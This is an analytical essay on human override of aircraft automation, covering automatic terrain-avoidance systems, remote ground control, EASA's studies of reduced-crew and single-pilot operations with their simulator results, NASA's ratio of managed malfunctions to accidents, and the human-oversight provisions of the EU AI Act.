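The mildest proposal is to give airliners a system like Auto-GCAS, which would act only in the last seconds before a collision with terrain. It would work without assessing the pilot's motives, because a pilot almost never has a good reason to fly an airliner into terrain. It would also protect lost or disoriented crews, who have been far more common than pilots who crashed deliberately. If the Germanwings aircraft had carried such a system, and no one person could have switched it off, the co-pilot could not have crashed as he did.

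The main difficulty is the switch that lets a pilot stop an automatic recovery. The F-16's designers included one because they could assume the pilot was acting in good faith. Honest pilots need such a switch when the system malfunctions, as the 737 MAX crews did, but a rogue pilot can use it too. Requiring both pilots to press it together would have kept the Germanwings co-pilot from using it while his captain was outside the cockpit, but it would also leave an honest pilot unable to stop a malfunctioning system if the other pilot had fallen ill.

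Spoofing is a further problem because it can give an aircraft a false position and set off a false terrain warning. An automatic system would then make the aircraft climb, whether or not the pilots believed the warning. Engineers would first have to give the system a position source that cannot be spoofed.

Terrain protection would also be weakest around airports, because airliners have to approach the ground to land. The alleged flydubai plan was to hit a terminal near the runways. A system would have to distinguish that flight path from a badly flown approach within seconds, using a map of buildings as well as hills.

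### Control from the ground

In 2006 Boeing patented an "uninterruptible" autopilot. According to Mint, the system would detect a security breach, lock the pilots out of the controls and transfer control to a certified pilot on the ground through an encrypted satellite link. Boeing has never put it into service. ПРАЙМ's *WSJ* (2026), a Russian agency's summary of another Wall Street Journal report, attributes this to fear of hacking, and Newsbomb's *Πιλότοι* adds concerns about privacy.

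The fear of hacking is well founded, because someone who obtained the key to a remote link might be able to take control of many aircraft, while a rogue pilot can destroy only one. The system would also have locked out the pilots aboard, who are best placed to resist. Encryption makes such an attack less likely, but the link would still replace a rare and limited danger with one that is perhaps rarer and has no obvious limit.

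A false trigger could do similar harm without an attacker. From the ground, the first seconds of the Qantas 72 and flydubai dives might have looked much alike, since each was a sudden, unexplained plunge from cruise. On the Qantas flight, the right response was to leave Sullivan in control. A ground pilot who took over would also have received the aircraft's false data, without feeling its motion or seeing the horizon. Even with a video link to the flydubai cockpit, someone would have had half a minute to decide which of two struggling men was the attacker.

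Software that monitors the crew would not settle this. Mint mentions Air-Guardian, an MIT system that tracks a pilot's eyes and looks for differences between what the pilot and the machine attend to. It may detect a distracted pilot, but a pilot carrying out a plan may well be paying close attention.

The Indian Express article puts the question of authority first, arguing that ground override has been technically possible for almost two decades but that no regulator has been willing to say who would control it. Each candidate has drawbacks. An airline would have to staff a control centre for an event that may never happen. A government could use the link on another country's aircraft, and three governments could claim control of a Dubai airline's aircraft flying over Saudi Arabia to Israel. Controllers handle many aircraft at once, and the Überlingen collision showed what can happen when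 one of them is overloaded.

The same article says there are only two coherent choices. An aircraft could be fully autonomous, with nobody aboard or on the ground able to turn it into a weapon, or it could keep a human at the controls and a second one to check the first. Full autonomy would still leave some human control, because somebody has to write and update the software. The argument for a second human is stronger, but the Germanwings crash shows that this safeguard fails when one of the two can lock the other out.

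Boeing seems to have chosen a middle course. ПРАЙМ reports that it is planning new automatic safeguards against accidental and deliberate crashes, with pilots keeping the final say. According to Arvinte, Boeing executives have privately discussed deliberate crashes as a leading source of airline deaths and have considered the risk in designing the next generation of aircraft. If pilots do keep the final say, a determined one can presumably defeat the safeguards, but they could still slow him down. An aircraft that resisted a dive for two minutes, or that required several actions before it would descend below the terrain ahead, would have given the flydubai rescuers more height to work with. It would have helped the Germanwings captain, who was locked out of the cockpit, only if he could also have got back in.

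## Flying with fewer pilots, or none

The Germanwings co-pilot was able to crash his aircraft because he was alone in the cockpit. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed routinely leaving one pilot alone there for up to two and a half hours at a time while the other sleeps. Taking away a pilot removes someone who might notice that the automation has gone wrong, but also someone who might interfere when it is working properly.

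European rules require two pilots on commercial flights in jets and in any aeroplane with more than nine passenger seats. After manufacturers approached EASA about changing these rules, the agency commissioned an EU-funded study from a group led by the Dutch aerospace centre NLR and including its German counterpart, DLR. The group delivered its final reports in June 2025.

### One pilot in cruise, or one for the whole flight

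The more modest proposal is called extended minimum-crew operations, or eMCO. Two pilots would take off and land together, but in cruise one would go to rest for up to 150 minutes. According to *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Zon and Roelen, 2025), the rest period could begin only if the autopilot was on, there were no significant failures, and no bad weather or other trouble was expected. If any of these conditions no longer held, or the workload became too high, the pilot at the controls would wake the other.

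Pilots already do something similar. European guidance allows one pilot at a time to nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to wake up properly. On the longest flights, airlines carry extra pilots so that the crew can take turns resting in a bunk while two pilots are normally at the controls. With eMCO, two pilots could share a flight that now needs three or four.

Single-pilot operations, or SiPO, would go further, with one pilot from take-off to landing. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) describes several possible replacements for the second pilot. A flight attendant or a commuting pilot could act as a reserve, automation could take over the second pilot's tasks, or an operator on the ground could watch several flights and help any that had a problem. Each flight could also have its own ground operator,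 but this would not save a salary and would make it harder for the pilot and the operator to talk.

Regulators have certified some small business jets, such as the HondaJet, for a single pilot. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck do not think this can simply be extended to airliners, because regulators accept a lower level of safety for small aircraft, partly on the ground that fewer people would die in a crash.

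### Nine crews in an A350 simulator

To assess eMCO, the researchers listed the tasks and emergencies of an ordinary flight and asked what would change if only one pilot were awake. They drew on published research, interviews, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments.

Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, put nine crews in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich. The copilot flew alone during the captain's simulated rest, which the captain spent in a briefing room or at a coffee bar. When the copilot called him back, the captain was supposed to watch for 15 minutes before doing anything, to allow for grogginess after sleep.

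In one scenario a passenger fell ill off Portugal and slowly got worse. Three copilots called the captain when a diversion began to look possible, and the other six waited until they were sure they needed one. Zon and Roelen report that those who called early had less work to do. Most of the nine still found the work manageable. The median rating for mental demand was 3 out of 10 while the copilot was alone and 4 after the captain resumed his duties. But the ratings varied widely, and one copilot gave 8.5 for mental demand and 9 for frustration.

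Five of the nine captains broke the 15-minute rule by entering data or joining in the decision early, and two were back at work within about 90 seconds of sitting down. This is understandable, since they had not been asleep and a passenger was unconscious. But a real captain who had just woken up would feel the same pressure to help and might not realize he was still impaired. Zon and Roelen note that people judge their own grogginess poorly.

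One copilot chose to divert to Lisbon without noticing that the airport was closed, and the crew found the mistake only after the captain returned. Zon and Roelen cite this as a sign of how vulnerable a lone pilot's decisions are. They may be right, but two pilots can miss the same notice: Niedermeier and Buch's table of results shows that the captain of another crew also chose Lisbon at first, after he had returned to his seat beside the copilot.

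The other scenario was a technical failure. One hydraulic system overheated, the copilot called the captain, and as the captain returned, a second hydraulic system lost fluid. The aircraft then depended on its electrical backup. The copilot had to work through two long lists of actions while the captain watched, as the rules required. Zon and Roelen conclude that the workload could become heavy in such a case and that a lone pilot could manage it only with a working autopilot. But a failure that adds to the pilots' work can also disconnect the autopilot, as happened on Air France 447 and on the 13 similar flights that ended safely.

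### Waking up to an engine fire

The A350 experiment did not include sleep, so another experiment studied it. Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier (2025), in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6*, had pilots report to an A320 simulator at three in the morning after less than four hours' sleep on average. At 6:30 the copilot put on a sleeping mask in his seat, and the captain flew alone. Electrodes on the copilot's face recorded whether he slept.

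In three crews, an airport closure cut the copilot's rest short after 67 minutes, and an engine caught fire three minutes later. In the other two, the copilot rested for the full two and a half hours, and the same fire started 40 minutes after the rest ended. The crews with a newly woken copilot fired the first extinguisher after an average of 1.2 minutes, compared with 1.0 for the other two, and the second after 2.0 minutes, compared with 1.8. They took much longer to clear the warning completely (6.1 minutes, compared with 2.3), but that step was not urgent, and one slow crew accounted for most of the difference.

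These times are weak evidence that being woken need not ruin a crew's response to a fire. The researchers wanted ten crews, each flying both versions, but could recruit only five. In one of the three interrupted crews, the copilot decided he was not fit to act, so the captain did both jobs and checked his own work. A fire is also about the easiest emergency to recognise. It comes with a loud warning and a checklist, which the failures that matter most for the override argument lack.

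The captain who had stayed awake may have been the weaker of the two pilots. Four of the five captains reported high fatigue while flying alone, and several pilots thought they had briefly nodded off. They were probably more tired than they would be on a real flight, because the experiment banned coffee and snacks and began in the middle of the night. But some of what they described would happen on a real flight too. To avoid waking their colleague, they moved less and called the cabin and the controllers less often. They were also reluctant to end his rest, even after recognising that the airport closure required it. One deliberately slowed his own work to give the copilot more time to wake up.

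### Illness, decompression and the missing second opinion

Sudden medical collapse is rare among airline pilots. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck cite a rate below one case per million flight hours. Partial incapacity seems to be far more common. Pilots in the study's survey reported noticing it in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours. The survey did not define the term, and the answers probably include ordinary tiredness. The respondents also have a professional interest in showing that pilots need each other. But even if only one report in a hundred described a pilot unfit to fly, that would be 20 cases per million hours.

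Pilots are good at noticing when the pilot beside them is incapacitated. In a 1971 simulator study, they took about 90 seconds on average to notice subtle incapacitation, with a range of 30 seconds to four minutes. Zon and Roelen found no instrument that could match this. Cameras can measure how far a pilot's eyes have closed, but may fail if the pilot wears sunglasses or the light changes, and pilots are likely to reject sensors worn on the body. A button that the pilot has to press every so often, as in some trains, would interrupt other work. On flights with cabin crew, which excludes cargo flights, the crew could check every 15 minutes, but if the pilot collapsed at a random moment, they would find out after seven and a half minutes on average.

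In cruise, a delay of a few minutes is probably survivable if the pilot is unconscious, because the autopilot holds the route and height and a second pilot is aboard. A confused pilot who is still pressing buttons is more dangerous and harder to detect. In single-pilot operations the delay matters much more, because the pilot may collapse just after take-off.

American accident records from the 1980s show how much a second pilot helped when the other was incapacitated. On scheduled airliners, investigators recorded 51 cases of incapacitation, and the other pilot landed safely every time. On charter and similar flights, there were 32 cases and 32 deaths, all on flights with one pilot. The comparison somewhat overstates the danger of single-pilot flying, since accident files are less likely to include a sick charter pilot who landed safely. The aircraft also had nothing like Autoland.

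After a rapid decompression at 35,000 feet, people can typically act usefully for only 15 to 30 seconds. In that time, the resting pilot would have to wake up, understand what had happened and put on a mask, which Zon and Roelen doubt is feasible. If the resting pilot failed, the pilot at the controls would have to handle the rest of the emergency alone.

Toilet breaks were a recurring concern. Healthy pilots go a little over two hours between visits to the toilet, but a pilot left alone for two and a half hours cannot leave the seat without waking a colleague, who may be unfit to fly for up to 35 minutes after being woken. Several pilots in the A320 experiment thought this would be a bigger problem than staying awake.

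The loss of cross-checking is the problem most directly relevant to override. Zon and Roelen call cross-checking one of the cornerstones of flying with two pilots, and found no technology or procedure that would replace it. They say the hardest failures for any crew to detect are those that trigger no alert and produce wrong but believable data, such as GPS spoofing. A lone, bored pilot seems unlikely to detect these better than two pilots would.

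It is uncertain how much worse one pilot would do than two. In the experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, two-person crews missed silent failures as often as people working alone. If the same is true in airliners, removing the second pilot would reduce *n*, the probability of noticing, by less than the unions fear for silent failures, which are the faults the override argument depends on. Removing the second pilot would matter more for slips that a colleague can see being made, such as typing a wrong altitude into a panel. It would also remove the person who might stop a pilot who intends harm. The study's scenario for security threats names bombs, hijackers and unruly passengers, but after Germanwings and the alleged flydubai attack, a scheduled period alone at the controls needs the same scrutiny.

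### "Not demonstrated" is a narrower finding than "unsafe"

Zon and Roelen assessed whether eMCO would be as safe as flying with two pilots at the controls and concluded that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated". EASA's summary adds that this finding is based on today's cockpit and is subject to the limits of the research.

The researchers did not show, however, that eMCO is more dangerous. Neither simulator experiment compared the lone pilots with crews who stayed together in the cockpit throughout, and both teams acknowledged that their samples were too small for statistics. The manufacturers did not describe the equipment they planned to install, so Zon and Roelen say repeatedly that they could not judge how well a system would help the crew. The researchers were assessing a future kind of flight in a present-day cockpit, with procedures written for the experiment.

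The study could hardly have reached the opposite conclusion. If airliners crash once in five million flights, showing with 95% confidence that a new way of flying is no worse would take about 15 million flights without a crash. No simulator programme can supply that many, so anyone arguing for equivalence has to show that something else does each job the second pilot does now. The researchers looked for those substitutes and found several missing.

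Some of the evidence shows faults in the proposal as it stood, not just a lack of proof. Five of the nine captains ignored the recovery rule, which makes it a bad rule whatever equipment is used with it. Two and a half hours without a toilet break will not suit many pilots, though shortening the rest period, as most of the A320 pilots suggested, could reduce that problem.

EASA put the burden of proof on those who want the change, which seems right when the existing arrangement has a long and good record. It has since turned its rulemaking towards what it calls a "Smart Cockpit", with tools that reduce workload and monitor alertness in two-pilot crews. It would reconsider smaller crews only if these tools prove useful with two pilots. Trying them this way first is safer, because a detector that misses a drowsy pilot does little harm when another pilot is present, but it will provide less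 evidence about how one pilot copes alone.

Roelen and van Droogenbroeck reason that because the only pilot in a single-pilot operation could collapse at any moment, the aircraft must be able to abandon a take-off, choose an airport and land without help. In practice, they write, it has to be capable of flying itself. The pilot would then add value by deciding what to do about events nobody foresaw. This is the purest form of the argument for human override, but it leaves the pilot with almost nothing to do until something very unusual happens, and Bainbridge thought people were worst at that kind of job.

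### What Airbus and the unions want

Airbus presented eMCO in 2022 as "an ambition for long haul flights". Roelen and van Droogenbroeck summarise its aims as managing drowsiness and incapacitation, simplifying the cockpit, giving the pilot more help with failures and making the aircraft more resilient, while preserving the pilot's role. Manufacturers argue that cockpits are already automated enough for one pilot to handle the cruise.

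Pilots' unions reject both proposals. The American union ALPA titled its 2019 white paper *The Dangers of Single-Pilot Operations*, and the European Cockpit Association has campaigned under the slogan "One means none". The slogan is fair in that an aircraft with only one pilot has none if that pilot falls ill. It fits SiPO better than eMCO, where the second pilot is asleep but aboard.

The manufacturers and the unions both have money at stake. An airliner that needs fewer pilots would be easier to sell, and the unions' members would lose jobs and bargaining power. These interests don't make either side's arguments wrong, but they are a reason to prefer measurements to assurances. The manufacturers' silence about their designs counts against them, because they were asking for a change in the rules and had the information needed to assess it.

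The savings are less certain than the dispute suggests. Zon and Roelen assumed that limits on pilots' working hours would not change, so they expected eMCO to bring no economic benefit, only the cost of new equipment and training. The proposal would save money if regulators later let two pilots work a longer flight because each has slept. It is therefore reasonable for the unions to ask about a later change to working hours as well as the current proposal.

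*Final report on stakeholder engagement* (Ferraiuolo, 2025) records that Airbus, Embraer, Dassault and the pilots' federations joined the project's consultation group. But because the topic was so sensitive, EASA asked the researchers to stop updating their own website and kept them out of conferences. It did publish the technical reports, including results that suited neither side.

### 157,000 successes for every accident

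Defenders of crews often say that accident statistics include pilots' failures but not their successes. In 2013, a working group of American regulators and industry tried to fill part of this gap with *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems*. Using observers' records from airline cockpits, the group reported that pilots deal with an aircraft malfunction on about 20% of normal flights.

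Jon Holbrook and colleagues at NASA turned this into a ratio in *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (2019). Between 2007 and 2016, airline jets made about 244 million flights and had 388 accidents. The researchers took human error to be involved in 80% of accidents, the upper end of the usual estimates:

244 million × 0.2 ≈ 49 million flights on which pilots managed a malfunction

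388 × 0.8 ≈ 310 accidents involving human error

49 million ÷ 310 ≈ 157,000

So pilots managed a malfunction about 157,000 times for every accident in which human error played a part. Holbrook and colleagues used this ratio to show how much safety researchers miss by studying only failures, and it serves that purpose well. But it does not mean that pilots prevent 157,000 crashes for each one they cause. If it did, 49 million flights in ten years, or one in five, would have crashed without the pilots' intervention.

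Most of those malfunctions would not have caused a crash. A minor fault that the crew handled with a short checklist counts as much as a double hydraulic failure. The count doesn't show the useful number, which is the share of these flights that would have crashed if nobody had acted.

The ratio is more informative as a break-even point. Pilots needed to save only one in 157,000 of the flights with a malfunction to prevent as many accidents as human error contributed to. But today's airliners cannot complete a flight without a pilot, so the fair comparison is with a hypothetical aircraft whose software flies the whole route and handles some malfunctions itself. The table shows how many accidents would be left for pilots to prevent over the ten years, under different assumptions.

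| Share of the 49 million flights that would have crashed if nobody had acted | Software handles none | Software handles 90% | Software handles 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 49,000 | 4,900 | 490 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4,900 | 490 | 49 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 490 | 49 | 5 |

If the number is above 310, the comparison favors pilots. Plausible values fall on both sides of 310, so we can't use the famous ratio to determine whether aircraft need pilots.

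Software could probably handle a large share of malfunctions, since most have a checklist and a checklist is already close to a program. Zon and Roelen themselves want aircraft to prompt each step and feed the effects of a failure directly into the landing calculations. The remaining cases would be those with no checklist, such as Qantas 72, and those in which the software itself is at fault.

Other flaws in the count make pilots look less useful than they are. It leaves out all the problems they catch on aircraft that are working properly, including controllers' mistakes, bad weather and false satellite positions. Pilots also shouldn't be blamed for all 310 accidents. Human error was "involved" in the 737 MAX crashes too, yet neither crew would have crashed without MCAS. Removing pilots also would not eliminate errors by the engineers who design and maintain the aircraft.

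The count does not show whether smaller crews could cope, because it does not separate the malfunctions that needed two pilots from those that one could have managed. The accident records from the 1980s are better evidence on that question, but only for cases of illness.

### Learned systems and the safety pilot

The automation in all the accidents described so far followed rules written by engineers. A learned system gets its behaviour from training on examples or in simulation, so engineers can't read through its rules to find a gap like the one in Airbus's 1.2-second hold. Test teams have therefore put a safety pilot aboard, with authority to take control.

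VISTA, the modified F-16 on which Singletary and colleagues later tested Guardrails, made 21 test flights under the control of machine-learned software between December 2022 and September 2023. The flights, part of a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, included mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, in which the two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other. DARPA reported that VISTA's safety pilots never had to switch the software off during the dogfights.

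The flying is impressive, but 21 flights without an intervention are limited evidence of safety. If the software needed an intervention on one flight in eight on average, there would still be about a 6% chance of seeing none in 21 flights (0.875²¹ ≈ 0.06). Not all 21 flights were dogfights. The team also changed more than 100,000 lines of code along the way, so the flights did not all test the same system.

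The safety pilots knew which manoeuvre was coming, expected trouble and had nothing more important to do than watch for it, much like Apollo 11's crew waiting for the radar. No airline can offer those conditions, and *n* was probably as high as it ever gets. A pilot supervising the same software for ten hours over an ocean would be more like the drowsy captains in the A320 simulator.

### Passengers with no pilot aboard

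China has gone furthest in doing without a pilot. In October 2023 its aviation regulator certified the design of EHang's EH216-S, a small electric aircraft with 16 propellers. It carries two passengers, who have no flight controls. In March 2025 the regulator gave two companies permission to operate it commercially, starting with sightseeing flights. The aircraft follows set routes while staff in a control centre monitor it.

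This is a different problem from flying an airliner. The flights are short and low, the routes are fixed, and two people are at risk instead of 200. If the software meets something unexpected, landing soon is nearly always a sensible response, but an airliner in the middle of the Atlantic doesn't have that option. The approval shows that a regulator will accept flight without a pilot when the task is narrow enough, but it is weak evidence about long-haul flying.

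The person who checks the automation is now on the ground, which raises the difficulties that Roelen and van Droogenbroeck describe for single-pilot airliners. The link to the aircraft has to be secure and reliable, and the operator may be bored for hours and then overloaded within seconds.

### What regulators ask of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains the most explicit legal description of override. People who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the Act's term for their tendency to rely on the system too much. These duties do not apply directly to aircraft, which have their own safety law, but the Act requires the European Commission to take them into account when it writes aviation rules.

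The 2024 edition of EASA's guidance on machine learning classifies systems by how much authority the human keeps. It covers systems that assist or work alongside a person, and leaves more independent automation for later. The FAA's 2024 roadmap distinguishes learned systems, which engineers freeze before service, from learning systems, which keep changing afterwards. It favours starting with uses where a failure would do little harm.

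These measures do more to ensure that a person can intervene than that the person will do so in time. In the first section's inequality, a stop button raises *a*, the probability of acting effectively. Awareness of automation bias may raise *n*, but in the experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, training people about this bias did not help them notice events that the system had missed.

Regulators could ask for evidence that the overseer works, as they do for a sensor. Test teams could plant silent faults, without telling the safety pilot when, and record how many the pilot catches and how quickly. The number of real takeovers is a poor measure of the software, because it also depends on how nervous or attentive the pilot is. But after each takeover, engineers can rerun the situation in a simulator without the pilot's input, as the BEA did for Air France 447, to see whether the aircraft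 would have crashed. That would separate rescues from needless interventions, which the count of 49 million flights cannot do.
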